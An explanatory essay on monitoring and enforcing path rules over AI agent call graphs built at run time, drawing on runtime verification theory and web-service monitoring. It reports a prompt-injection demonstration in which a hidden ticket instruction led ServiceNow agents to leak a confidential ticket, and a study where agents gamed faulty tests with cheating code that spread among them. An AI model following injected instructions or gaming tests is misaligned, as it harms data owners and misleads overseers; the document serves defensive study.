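# Checking the safety of agent call graphs that are assembled at run time

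## Call graphs that form while agents run

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task that a person describes in ordinary language. The model chooses an action, reads the result, and chooses the next action until the task ends. Some actions are tool calls, which are requests to outside software, for example to query a database, search the web, or send an email. Others are delegations, in which the agent hands all or part of a task to another agent, which then makes its own tool calls and delegations. A run's call graph is the record of which agents and tools called which others during the run.

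In a conventional program, the programmer writes the calls down, so a reviewer can work out most of the call graph from the source code before anyone runs it. A reviewer can learn much less from an agent's source code, which contains a loop and some way of reaching tools, because the model's choices determine the order of the calls. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) note in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that one agent can take different routes through the same task on different runs, and they have seen routes of a handful of steps and routes of thousands.

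Call graphs that form while agents run make safety harder to check, because many of the things an organisation wants to forbid are sequences of actions. Reading a database and sending an email are each harmless alone, but an email sent after a read may leak data. A rule against such leaks is a path rule, which means that whether it allows an action depends on what happened earlier in the run, possibly in other agents. Since the full graph doesn't exist before the run, other software has to check path rules while the agents work.

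### How a run builds its graph

The smallest step in a call graph's growth is the model's choice of its next tool. In 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). Its specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the language model can find and invoke them based on its own reading of the situation. The list of available tools may also change over time. The specification recommends that a person be able to deny any tool call, but does not require this.

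Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, is the corresponding standard for communication between agents. An agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents read the card and delegate work to it without a human arranging the handoff, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). As Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0* (2026), the caller gets the card, a task number and status updates, but gets no information about the other agent's tools, memory or plan. Ghumare's example is a planning agent that passes a routing job to a vendor's agent it has had no prior contact with. The planner can trace the call graph only as far as the vendor's agent, which may make a dozen further calls.

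An agent can also look for helpers during a task. A2A's documentation describes registries that an agent can query, for example to find every agent with an image-generation skill. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a working draft written for the internet's standards body, treats discovery as another action in the agent's loop. When its tools are not enough, the agent queries a directory and adds the results to its working set. In an open search across the internet, the results may point to further agents, so the set of agents within reach can grow during the task.

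Finally, an agent can create its own sub-agents. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how the model in its coding agent can write a script that runs tens to hundreds of sub-agents in parallel in one session. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 can deploy up to 100, and Kimi's announcement says the feature lets models decide when to split up work and how to delegate it. In both products, the model creates part of the call graph itself, seconds or minutes before the calls take place.

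### Combinations that nobody designed

AppOmni, a security software company, documented an example of this in Now Assist, the AI agents offered by the business-software maker ServiceNow. The Hacker News (2025) reported the finding that November. AppOmni's researcher Aaron Costello deployed two standard agents, one that reads and sorts support tickets and one that can read and change records, without linking them in any workflow. However, ServiceNow's default settings put agents on the same channel into one team and let them discover each other, often without the customer realising it.

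Costello then used a low-privileged account to file a ticket with instructions hidden in its text. When an administrator asked the sorting agent to deal with the ticket, the agent followed the hidden instructions, and the platform let it recruit the more powerful agent for the parts it could not do alone. The contents of a confidential ticket ended up in a ticket that the low-privileged account could read. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on the whole time. The agents ran with the administrator's rights, so the access rules allowed every step.

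ServiceNow confirmed to Costello that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. Costello told reporters that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" and follows from the default configuration. MIT's AI Agent Index lists it as risk research, not as an incident, because it was a researcher's demonstration. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such behaviour, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But the default settings are on record, and the agents could combine this way without a fault in either. AppOmni mainly recommends having a person supervise powerful tools and splitting agents into small teams. Small teams limit the damage, but agents within a team can still combine in the same way.

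*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that testing each agent thoroughly before it meets the others is enough to prevent trouble of this sort. In 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid set programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, and the instructions forbade tricks for passing it. Agents could honestly submit correct code that failed the test or report the test as faulty, or they could cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer it expected.

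When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents running the same model into teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. The record automatically labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' code, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

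These percentages are not a reliable guide to other settings. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, most of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. On a second problem in the same large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Results also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Some of the effect also appeared without teammates, since 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when Vaid gave them one extra sentence saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted.

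The narrower point still holds, however. For several models, the rate of cheating when working alone was a poor predictor of the rate when working among other agents, even though the weights and the rule in the instructions were the same. Vaid concludes that evaluations should let agents see one another's graded work.

A monitor that logged only delegations would have missed the cheating in this study, because it spread through a file that the agents read and no agent had to delegate anything to another. Rejecting the cheats did not stop the spread. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them there cheated anyway.

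### Events, monitors and gates

Runtime verification is the branch of computer science concerned with checking a running system's behaviour against a formal specification. It predates language-model agents by decades, and its vocabulary fits them well. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, calls any observation about a system an event. For agents, the useful events are calls, returns, messages and approvals. The trace is the sequence of events so far. A monitor is software that reads events as they occur and checks the trace against a rule, which engineers often write in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. At any point, the monitor's verdict is satisfied, violated or, if the trace so far is not enough to decide, undecided.

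The instrumentation is the code that extracts events from the system and passes them to the monitor, so it limits what the monitor can do. If the instrumentation reports delegations but not file reads, the monitor cannot recover the file reads, however well it is designed.

A monitor can read a log after the run has ended, or read events during the run without making the system wait. Either way it can detect a violation, so that someone can shut an agent down, warn a customer or fix a setting, but the harmful action may already have taken effect. To prevent the action, the system has to hold it at a point called a gate until the monitor returns a decision. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) similarly distinguishes events that only report an operation from events that pause it until a decision is made.

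Each gate makes the system wait, which adds to the monitoring's overhead, along with extra memory and message data. A gate can also block an action that broke no rule, which is a false refusal. An organisation can only put gates where it controls the software. Kaptein and colleagues point out that some outside agent services expose logs but no place to intercept an action, so the organisation can detect violations there but not block them. They add that an agent able to write and run its own code might find a way around a gate.

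### A rule about a path

Suppose a company runs an intake agent that handles customers' requests. One of its runs produces this trace:

1. The intake agent reads customer record *r* from a database.
2. It searches the company's registry for an agent that can write summaries, and finds one.
3. It delegates the summary to that agent and passes along text from *r*.
4. The summarising agent calls a mail agent and hands over the finished summary.
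5. The mail agent sends the summary to an address outside the company.

All three agents run inside the company. (If the summarising agent belonged to an outside firm, step 3 would already be a release.) The company's access rules allow each of these calls. An intake agent has to read customer records, agents may delegate to anything in the registry, and the mail agent exists to write to people outside. But the company also forbids anything derived from record *r* from leaving the organisation unless a person approved the release of *r* earlier in the task. Nobody approved anything in the trace above, so step 5 breaks this rule.

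The natural place for a check is the mail agent, the last component before the outside world. Suppose a second run differs only in that a manager approves the release of *r* after step 1. The summary and the address are the same in both runs, but the rule forbids the email in the first and allows it in the second. A check *c* that reads only the mail agent's incoming request *m* returns the same value, *c*(*m*), in both runs, so it either allows the leak in the first or wrongly refuses the email in the second. A better filter or a larger model inside the check would not help, because *m* does not show whether the manager approved the release.

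Moving the check to an earlier component does not help either. At step 1 nothing has left the company, and refusing the read would stop the intake agent from doing its job. At step 3 the summarising agent has not yet chosen to call the mail agent, so there is no email to check. At step 4 the summarising agent has some text but no record of who approved what, and there may be no sign that the text came from *r*.

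The usual safeguards have the same problem here, as Kaptein and colleagues argue they do for path rules in general. Barring the mail agent from writing to outside addresses would stop the leak, but it would also block every legitimate email to those addresses. A content filter can catch an account number, but a paraphrase of *r* may not contain one. An instruction in the agents' prompts makes the leak less likely but doesn't block it. The company could have a person approve every outgoing email, but that is a different and much more expensive rule. A reviewer who sees only the email is also no better placed to spot the leak than the check at the mail agent.

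A more promising repair is to send the history along with the data. The intake agent could label the text "from *r*, release not approved", and each later agent could pass the label on. The mail agent could then run its check using only its own input. This works if every agent keeps the label intact, including any agent that the intake agent has only just found and cannot inspect. The check would still depend on what happened in other components, but the message would now carry that part of the trace.

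Before software can apply the rule, "derived from" needs a careful definition. This is hard because anything in a language model's input can influence its output in ways that no comparison of the two texts would reveal. A cautious definition counts the result of reading *r* as derived from *r*, along with everything an agent produces after it has received something derived from *r*. A monitor can apply this definition from the events alone, without judging what any text means. However, the definition causes more false refusals. If the intake agent later emails an outside supplier about a delivery within the same task, that email also counts as derived from *r*. A looser definition would cover the email only if it revealed something from *r*, but the monitor would need a reliable way to judge that.

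"Approved" is easier to define. It must refer to an event in which a person released *r* in this task. A model's statement that someone approved it is not evidence, as Ferrando remarks. "Earlier" means before step 5. A sent email can't be reliably recalled, so a monitor that reads the mail log afterwards can report the leak but can't enforce the rule. Enforcement requires a check that can block the email before it is sent. To decide correctly at that point, the monitor needs the database read, both handoffs and any approval, with an identifier linking them to the same task.

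## What a monitor can decide and what it can prevent

Even if a monitor receives all of those events, it has only the part of the run that has already happened. For some rules, no finite part of a run is enough for a verdict. For others, the monitor can report a violation but cannot stop it. Researchers in runtime verification and computer security worked out most of these limits before language-model agents existed. Their results also apply to agents because they depend only on the trace and the rule, not on the kind of program that produced the trace.

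### Writing rules in temporal logic

Most of this work uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977. Its basic statements, called propositions, each describe a single event, such as "this event is an outgoing email". Temporal operators relate each event to the ones before and after it. In the table, ¬ means "not".

| Operator | Meaning at a given event | Example |
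|---|---|---|
| always, G *p* | *p* holds now and at every later event | G ¬delete: no event deletes a database |
| eventually, F *p* | *p* holds now or at some later event | F report: a report comes at some point |
| until, *p* U *q* | *q* holds now or later, and *p* holds at every event before that | ¬send U approve: an approval comes, and no email goes out before it |
| previous, Y *p* | *p* held at the event just before this one | Y read: the last event was a database read |
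| once, P *p* | *p* holds now or held at some earlier event | P approve: someone has approved |
| since, *p* S *q* | *q* holds now or held earlier, and *p* has held at every event after that | ¬withdraw S approve: someone approved, and nobody has withdrawn the approval since |

The example rule about customer record *r* becomes G(send → P approve). Here "send" stands for an outgoing email containing something derived from *r*, "approve" for a person's release of *r*, and the arrow for "implies". The similar formula ¬send U approve is stricter because "until" requires that the approval eventually come, so a run with no approval and no such email would violate it.

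### Satisfied, violated or undecided

LTL formulas ordinarily describe runs that go on for ever, while a monitor has a finite trace. The usual way to bridge the gap is to consider every way the run could continue. In the definition that Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, take as their starting point, the verdict on a formula after a finite trace is:

- satisfied, if every infinite continuation of the trace makes the formula true;
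- violated, if no infinite continuation does;
- undecided, in all other cases.

For G ¬delete, the verdict is undecided until an agent deletes a database, and violated from then on. For F approve, it is undecided until someone approves, and satisfied from then on. Bollig (2026) proves in *Runtime Verification* that definite verdicts are permanent, so a monitor can stop checking a rule once it reaches one. Amjad and colleagues point out that "undecided" means the formula has no truth value yet, rather than being a third truth value.

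The verdict on a compound formula does not follow from the verdicts on its parts. "Eventually an email, or eventually something other than an email" is satisfied before the run starts, because any event makes it true, although each half alone is undecided. "Eventually an approval, or eventually a refusal" also has two undecided halves, but it is undecided as a whole. The standard method therefore builds one automaton (a machine with finitely many states that changes state as events arrive) for the entire formula. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) identifies two conversions in this method, each of which can make the automaton exponentially larger.

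A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so within a finite number of events and nothing later can repair the violation, as with G ¬delete. A rule is a co-safety property if every run that satisfies it does so within a finite number of events, as with F approve. A rule is monitorable if, after any finite trace, some continuation would still lead to a definite verdict. Monitorability is a weak condition because it requires only that a verdict remain possible.

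### Why "eventually" is too weak a promise

Consider the rule that every request eventually gets an answer, or G(request → F answer). Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, uses it as an example of a rule with no finite evidence either way. To see why, take any finite trace, with any number of requests still open:

1. Let the run continue with an answer to everything open, and then with no further requests. Every request has its answer, so the whole run satisfies the rule.
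2. Let the same trace continue instead with a new request, and then with no answers at all. The run breaks the rule.
3. Since both continuations are possible, the verdict on the trace is undecided.
4. Nothing in the argument depended on which trace it was, so the verdict stays undecided however long the monitor waits.

Chen and colleagues conclude that, for a similar rule about notifications, code a developer writes to handle a violation will never run, and the monitor slows the system down with no benefit.

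Adding a deadline to the rule that every request gets an answer makes it a safety property, because every violation then shows up after finitely many events. Suppose the deadline is *k* = 3 steps. If a request arrives at event 7 and events 7 to 10 contain no answer, the rule is broken at event 10, whatever happens afterwards. The monitor only needs a counter for the oldest open request. The counter advances only when events arrive, so if an agent hangs and emits nothing, the deadline never passes unless the trace also includes clock ticks.

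Most agent tasks end, so if the end of a task is recorded as an event, the rule can be that no task ends with a request still open. The monitor can check this when the end event arrives, which makes it a safety property too, and a gate could hold back the agent's final result until the missing answer comes. An agent that never finishes would not break this rule, even if it left a request unanswered.

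The trace's explicit end marker matters because without it, a run may stop at any point without notice. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) shows that for such runs, only trivial rules have a monitor that is never wrong and reports every satisfaction and every violation. A rule is trivial if all runs satisfy it or none does. The run might be over before its first event, so the monitor needs a verdict on the empty trace. Verdicts are permanent, so this one applies to every possible run.

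Their paper also shows that a rule can count as "monitorable" even if no monitor can detect some violations of it. The rule "no failure ever occurs, and success eventually comes" is monitorable under the most common definition because a failure could always still happen and show that the rule was broken. But a run that never fails and never succeeds also breaks the rule, and no monitor will report it.

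Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz (2015) observe in *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* that a rule is monitorable if some forbidden event would break it at once, even if that event never occurs in practice. A tiny monitor can then wait for the event for ever. For example, adding "and no agent ever reports the year as 1850" to the request rule would make it monitorable, but the monitor would be no more useful than before.

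### How the classes fit together

All safety and co-safety properties are monitorable, but Bollig gives examples to show that some monitorable properties are neither. One is F *p* ∨ G *r* ("eventually *p*, or always *r*"), which is monitorable because an event with *p* could always come and satisfy it. Formulas such as G F *p*, which requires *p* to happen infinitely often, are not monitorable. Joining monitorable rules with "and", "or" and "not" always gives another monitorable rule, so an organisation can check that each rule is monitorable before combining them.

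Deciding whether a formula is monitorable is at least as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial memory, and exponential memory is enough to do it. Diekert and colleagues established these bounds, and Bollig still gives them in 2026. Bauer had offered a proof that memory polynomial in the formula's length is enough, but it relied on an earlier claim that polynomial memory is enough to recognise liveness properties, which are rules that no finite trace can break. Diekert and colleagues showed that this claim is false, because recognising liveness properties can take exponential memory.

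The gap matters little for formulas of the size people write. Chen and colleagues built a tool, Monic, that classified 97 standard formulas in 0.07 seconds on an ordinary laptop.

### Remembering the past with a few bits

Rules like the example, G(send → P approve), are convenient to monitor because whether each event is allowed depends only on the trace so far. When an email is about to go out, the trace either contains an approval or doesn't, and no later event can change that, so the rule is a safety property. The monitor can also check the rule without storing the trace.

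To see how this works, suppose a manager can withdraw an approval as well as give one. An email may then go out only if somebody approved the release of *r* and nobody has withdrawn the approval since, which is ¬withdraw S approve. The value of a "since" formula at one event follows from that event and from the value one event earlier:

(*p* S *q*) at event *i* = *q* at *i*, or (*p* at *i* and (*p* S *q*) at *i* − 1)

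Before the first event, the value is false. "Once" works the same way but is simpler. P *p* is true at event *i* if *p* holds there or if P *p* was true at event *i* − 1. To keep the following five-event example short, we treat every email sent after the database read as derived from *r*.

| Event | Once read | Approved and not withdrawn since | Rule at this event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intake agent reads *r* | true | false | holds |
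| 2. Manager approves the release | true | true | holds |
| 3. Intake agent delegates the summary | true | true | holds |
| 4. Manager withdraws the approval | true | false | holds |
| 5. Mail agent tries to send the summary | true | false | broken |

The approval at event 2 makes the "since" formula true. Event 3 is neither an approval nor a withdrawal, so the formula stays true. The withdrawal at event 4 makes it false, and it is still false when the email comes up at event 5. If the manager had not withdrawn the approval, the formula would be true at event 5 and the email could be sent.

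The monitor reads each new event along with two stored bits, then overwrites the bits. It would still need only two bits after five million events. In general, a past-time formula needs one bit for each "previous", "once" or "since" it contains, and the work per event depends on the length of the formula, not the length of the run.

### What a monitor can prevent

Fred Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor whose only power is to halt the program can enforce only safety properties. If a run breaks a rule, the monitor has to halt it after some finite trace. It will also halt every other run that begins with the same trace, because it cannot tell them apart. If one of those other runs would have obeyed the rule, the monitor has halted a legitimate run. The monitor avoids this mistake only if every run that begins with that trace breaks the rule, which is what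 the definition of a safety property requires.

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can do more than halt the program. The edit automata described in Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker's 2005 paper *Edit Automata* can also suppress and insert actions. Suppose an agent must book either both a flight and a hotel or neither. This isn't a safety property, because a run with only a flight booked can still comply by booking a hotel later. A monitor that can only halt must either refuse a flight that the agent might have followed with a hotel, or allow it with no assurance that the hotel will follow. An edit automaton can hold back the flight booking until the agent requests a hotel and then release both, so no flight is booked if that request never comes.

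This approach is a problem for agents because an agent chooses its next step after reading the result of the last one, and a booking that the monitor is holding has no result yet. The monitor would have to return a false confirmation or keep the agent waiting, and an agent waiting for its flight confirmation may never try to book the hotel. A gate that refuses a single action and lets the agent continue is a more modest kind of suppression. It avoids this problem because a refusal is a truthful result.

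Schneider's condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a monitor can't block everything it observes. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2013), by David Basin, Vincent Jugé and colleagues, centres on the distinction between actions a monitor can control and those it can only observe. A monitor can only observe the passage of time, for example. If the trace includes a clock, "every request gets an answer within ten seconds" is a safety property, and a monitor can detect the moment an agent breaks it. But the violation happens when the clock reaches the deadline, and no monitor can stop the clock. A monitor can enforce a safety property by blocking only if it controls every step that could violate the property.

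A system of agents has many such uncontrollable steps, including a customer's incoming message, a manager's withdrawal of an approval, and any tool call made inside an outside firm's agent. The example rule passes the test because it can be broken only when an email leaves the company, and the company can block the email at that point. A rule that no outsider may hold a copy of *r* after a manager withdraws approval would fail the test. If *r* had already been emailed out, the withdrawal itself would break the rule, and the monitor could only report the violation.

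### Rules that one run cannot settle

So far, each rule has been a condition on a single run. The looser definition of "derived from" in the previous section, under which an email counts only if it reveals something from *r*, involves several runs. One way to make it precise is to ask whether the outgoing emails would have been different if *r* had contained something else. This compares the actual run with runs that never took place. Rules that compare several runs are called hyperproperties, and they include many definitions of secure information flow.

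A single trace contains only one version of *r*, so it can't show what the agents would have written for a different version. A tester could run the task twice with different records and compare the emails. *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) models this kind of evidence as a finite set of finite traces. The comparison is harder with language models, because random sampling may produce different emails even when both runs use the same record.

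A monitor can apply the cautious definition to a single run, without the comparison. If the trace includes every channel through which agents pass text, the monitor catches everything that counts as a leak under the looser definition, but with more false refusals.

Ciccone and colleagues describe an approximation that errs in the other direction. They replace a rule with the strictest safety property that every run obeying the rule also obeys. A monitor for this weaker rule reports violations at exactly the same points as a monitor for the original, so it never raises a false alarm, but it misses whatever the original monitor could not detect. For "every request eventually gets an answer", the method gives a rule that allows everything. They also add a verdict for traces after which no conclusion is possible, so that a monitor can shut itself down once it can't detect anything more.

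Other rules concern what a system could do at a given moment, rather than what it did. Logicians call these branching-time properties because they refer to the different ways a run could continue. In *If At First You Don't Succeed*, Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb give the example of a server that must not be able to close its connection in any state where it can receive a query. A run that begins with a query does not show whether the server could have closed the connection instead.

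Two runs from the same starting state can reveal a violation if one begins with a query and the other with a close. Later in a run, this argument becomes unreliable because two runs with the same visible events may have reached different internal states. If each state allows only one of the two actions, the system has not broken the rule. Achilleos and colleagues therefore need to assume that some actions always lead to the same state. This is a strong assumption for agents, whose next step may depend on random sampling. For a rule such as "an agent that can read customer records must not be able to email outsiders", inspecting the agent's permissions is easier than collecting runs.

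### When the list of agents is open

Another limit of LTL as described so far is that its formulas use a fixed list of propositions, which somebody has to write before the run. A company could write one proposition for "a person approved the release of record 1", another for record 2, and so on, but not for records that don't exist yet. The same problem arises in call graphs when an agent will find other agents in a registry or create them during the task.

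The remedy is to let rules quantify over agents and data. The example rule then requires that, for every record *r*, whenever an email with something derived from *r* goes out, someone has already approved the release of *r*. One formula covers any number of records and ties each email to the right approval, so approval for one customer's record doesn't release another's.

The monitor needs more memory for this. The recurrence for "since" still works, but each stored bit becomes a set. The monitor now keeps the set of all records for which "approved and not withdrawn since" is true, instead of a single bit. It adds a record when the record is approved and removes it when the approval is withdrawn. The formula still fixes the number of sets, but their size depends on how many records the agents handle.

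Many tools keep a separate small monitor for each combination of values, as Chen and colleagues describe. If a rule relates agents to records, 100 sub-agents and 1,000 records could require up to 100,000 monitors. Chen and colleagues work out that a tool can safely delete a monitor when no later event could lead it to a verdict that anyone has asked for. If managers can give and withdraw approvals throughout a task, a withdrawal followed by an email could always break the example rule, so the tool would have to keep these monitors until the task ends.

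First-order logic, the standard logic of the quantifiers "for every" and "there is", cannot on its own express that a chain of calls, however long, connects two agents.

### Do the rules people want fall in the easy class?

The easiest rules to monitor and enforce are safety properties with a fixed list of propositions. There is little evidence so far on whether organisations mostly want rules of this kind.

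The 97 formulas that Monic classified come from a well-known catalogue of software specification patterns that Matthew Dwyer and colleagues compiled in the 1990s. Chen and colleagues found that 55 are monitorable. For 40 of these a monitor can find only violations, for 6 only satisfactions, and for 9 either. The other 42 are not monitorable, so a run can reach a point after which no verdict is possible. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2018) gives an earlier count that differs by one formula, and shows that all 97 become monitorable under a robust version of the logic, which grades how badly a run breaks a rule.

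These figures suggest that people who write specifications without monitors in mind will often write something a monitor can't decide. But the catalogue lists each pattern once, regardless of how often people use it, and it predates language-model agents by decades.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence specific to agents. It describes a tool of the same name that extracts a workflow graph from programs written in four popular agent frameworks. The tool checks the graph for structural faults, such as dead ends, and checks temporal rules along every path before deployment. It can also check the rules against events during a run. The check before deployment can find problems that testing misses. In one workflow, it found a path with no human review after an agent drafts an email, but none of the ten random traces for that workflow followed it.

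This advantage depends on having the graph in advance. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that if the workflow changes during execution, their guarantees do not hold until someone checks the new graph. When agents assemble the call graph as they run, only the monitor can still be used. It is fast, and with five rules loaded it processed 1,000 events in 4 milliseconds.

The rule language has seven forms, all of which compile into small automata that detect violations after finitely many events. To test whether these forms are enough, Xavier and colleagues wrote 15 policies covering areas such as privacy, software deployment and compliance. One forbids deleting database tables, and another requires an agent that fetches personal data to anonymise it within three steps. All 15 fit the language, and none needed past-time operators or full LTL.

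This evidence is limited because the people who designed the language also wrote the policies and made sure that the set used all seven forms. They admit that this biases the set, since they were unlikely to propose a requirement their grammar could not express. They drew on outside sources, including European data protection law and the auditing standard SOC 2, but they say that only a survey of rules from independent production systems could settle the question.

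Translating requirements into formulas is another problem. Agentproof's notation includes "a -> F b", which looks like LTL's "if *a*, then eventually *b*". No monitor could report a violation of that, so the tool compiles it into a different rule: after *a*, *b* must occur before *a* occurs again. Five of the 15 policies have this form, including the deployment approval rule, "tool:deploy -> F tool:approve", which the paper links to SOC 2's controls on software changes.

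As written, this rule puts the approval after the deployment. Under the published construction, a single deployment with no approval doesn't violate it, because the monitor reports a violation only at a second deployment. A company would presumably want no deployment to happen without an earlier approval, or G(deploy → P approve). That rule has the same form as the example rule, and a monitor could enforce it with one bit of memory, but Agentproof's language has no "once" operator (P). Its propositions also match only tool names, action types, decisions and tags, so even with that operator it could not check that the approval was for the same piece of software.

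## Monitoring web services composed at run time

Companies met a similar problem in the 2000s, when they began to build applications out of web services. A web service is a program that other programs call over a network, often owned by a different company. An application could choose its services while it ran (late binding), and a service's owner could change the service at any time. Baresi and Guinea (2005), in *Dynamo*, argued that testing before deployment could not account for such changes, so checking had to continue at run time.

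Web services were easier to check than agents in one respect. A programmer usually specified the order of the calls, and only the services that answered them were chosen at run time.

### Checks around each call

BPEL (Business Process Execution Language) is a language for writing an application as a workflow of calls to web services. A central program, the engine, runs the workflow and makes the calls. *Self-supervising BPEL Processes* (2011) describes a later system by Baresi and Guinea that adds checks to the engine before or after any step that exchanges messages with anything outside the workflow. The engine waits for the result of each check before it continues the workflow.

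A rule specifies a step, a condition, and what to do if the condition fails, such as retrying, switching to another service or halting. The client writes the conditions because web services rarely published any. A condition can use the workflow's own data, data from an outside probe, or values the monitor stored earlier, even in previous runs.

Their example is a hospital workflow that sends scans to a remote centre for analysis. One rule requires the centre to have answered at least 95% of the past two hours' requests within two minutes:

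1. After each request, the monitor stores the response time, or −1 if no answer came.
2. Before the next request, it retrieves the stored times and computes the share under two minutes.
3. If the share is below 95% and the workflow still uses the original centre, the monitor sends the request to a backup centre.

(The formula printed in the paper has the comparison the wrong way round, so it would abandon a centre for being reliable.)

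Baresi and Guinea measured the overhead with all services running locally, which makes it look as large as possible. Intercepting a step took 30 milliseconds even when no rule applied to it, compared with 300 milliseconds for the average step. The step with the reliability rule took 2.07 times as long, and the step with a simple check on a reservation number took 1.27 times as long. None of their users complained about the speed, but many said they did not use late binding, so their experience is weak evidence about services chosen at run time.

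The engine can only intercept calls that the workflow itself makes. If the centre forwards a scan to a subcontractor, the engine receives no event for that call. SafeTree addresses this gap with rules over whole trees of service calls. Rules about paths also take some manual work. To enforce the rule about record *r*, a designer would need one check that stores the approval and another that looks it up before the email is sent.

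### Rules over the data in messages

A temporal logic can express the order of messages directly. *Runtime Enforcement of Web Service Message Contracts with Data* (Hallé and Villemaire, 2012) treats a service as a black box that a client knows only through its messages. The paper reports rules in Amazon's and Google's documentation that the standard interface descriptions could not express. For example, Amazon's shopping-cart service returned an error if a client added an item already in the cart, because the client was supposed to edit the quantity instead. Google's payment service told merchants to wait for two notifications before shipping an order.

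Their logic, LTL-FO+, extends LTL with "for every" (∀) and "there is", which range over the values in a given field of the current message. With X for "at the next message", they write the cart rule roughly as follows:

G(∀ *i* in CartCreate.item: X(∀ *c* in CartCreateResponse.cart: G(∀ *d* in CartAdd.cart: (*c* = *d* → ∀ *j* in CartAdd.item: *i* ≠ *j*))))

The monitor doesn't need a list of everything Amazon sells, because it only handles values that have appeared in messages. It keeps a record of what the remaining messages must satisfy, and updates this as each message arrives:

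1. The client asks for a new cart containing book 12. The monitor records a condition on the next message.
2. Amazon replies that the new cart is number 7. The condition becomes "from now on, no request to add items to cart 7 may contain book 12".
3. The client asks to add book 12 to cart 7. The condition can no longer hold, so the verdict is "violated" and the monitor blocks the request.

The formula is narrower than the documented rule because it covers only the items in the cart when the client creates it. If the client later adds book 30 in two separate requests, the formula still holds, although Amazon would return an error. As with Agentproof's deployment rule, a monitor could enforce the formula perfectly and still miss violations of the documented rule.

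Hallé and Villemaire built a monitor called BeepBeep that runs in the client's browser. They tested it on 100 generated sessions of 10 to 10,000 messages, with up to 10 carts and 1,000 different items. Apart from about 10 milliseconds at start-up, checking took well under a millisecond per message and did not slow down in long sessions. These sessions contained only valid requests, so the test did not measure how well BeepBeep catches violations. In a test on Amazon's live service, with 11 rules and a slow netbook, the overhead was around 3%.

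BeepBeep reports a violation when a message completes it, even if the violation became unavoidable earlier. Detecting violations as soon as they become unavoidable would require solving a computationally hard problem after every message. *Runtime enforcement of first-order LTL properties on data-aware business processes* (De Masellis and Su, 2013) describes a monitor that gives its verdict as early as possible, but the memory it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the rule.

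### Choosing services by their declared behaviour

A planner with enough information about each service in advance could avoid unsafe combinations without a monitor. *Security Issues in Service Composition* (Bartoletti, Degano and Ferrari, 2006) takes this approach. Each service comes with a history expression, which describes the security-relevant actions it may take and their possible orders. Before the client runs, a trusted planner works out which combinations of services could answer the client's requests. It accepts a combination only if every history that could result satisfies every policy in force.

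In the paper's example, a small device downloads a program from one service and has another service run it. The device can download either of two programs. The "reader" only reads local data, and its policy allows it to run only on certified hosts. The "copier" reads local data and then writes it back to the service that supplied the program. Of the two hosts, the certified one forbids any write after a read, and the uncertified one has no policy.

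| Program | Host | Possible history | Planner's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Certified | certified, read | accept |
| Reader | Uncertified | read | reject: the reader's policy requires a certified host |
| Copier | Certified | certified, read, write | reject: the host's policy forbids the write |
| Copier | Uncertified | read, write | accept: no policy applies |

Each of the four services, considered alone, meets the device's requests. The two rejected plans fail because one service's behaviour conflicts with another's policy, so checking each service separately would have missed the conflict. The planner enforces only the policies somebody wrote, so if the device's owner objects to the copier on the uncertified host, the owner has to add a policy against copying.

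Bartoletti and colleagues prove that an accepted plan never violates a policy, so they don't need a monitor. The descriptions may include histories that the code never produces, so the planner can reject a safe combination before the run starts.

The guarantee also depends on the planner's information staying correct. The planner derives each description from the service's code and has to certify the service again whenever the code changes. It plans with the services that exist when the client starts. A plan can list alternatives in case a service disappears, but Bartoletti and colleagues leave open how to check new services incrementally as they appear. Each of their policies covers the history at only one site, so none can express the example rule if the manager's approval and the outgoing email happen at different sites.

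### One protocol with a monitor for each participant

Session types formally describe conversations between programs. As *CoMPSeT* (2025) explains, the classical method starts with a global type, which sets out who may send what to whom, and in what order. Projection then derives a local type for each participant, covering only the messages that participant sends or receives. A type checker compares each participant's program with its local type before the programs run.

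That last step is impossible if the program's language doesn't support it or another organisation holds the code. Bocchi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring Networks through Multiparty Session Types*, therefore put a monitor around each program that nobody can check in advance. Their example is a cash machine session between a client, an authenticator and a bank server:

1. The client sends its login details to the authenticator, which tells the client and the server whether the login succeeded.
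2. If it did, the server sends the client the balance *b*.
3. The client withdraws an amount *w*, where *w* > 0 and *b* − *w* ≥ 0, or makes a deposit, or quits.
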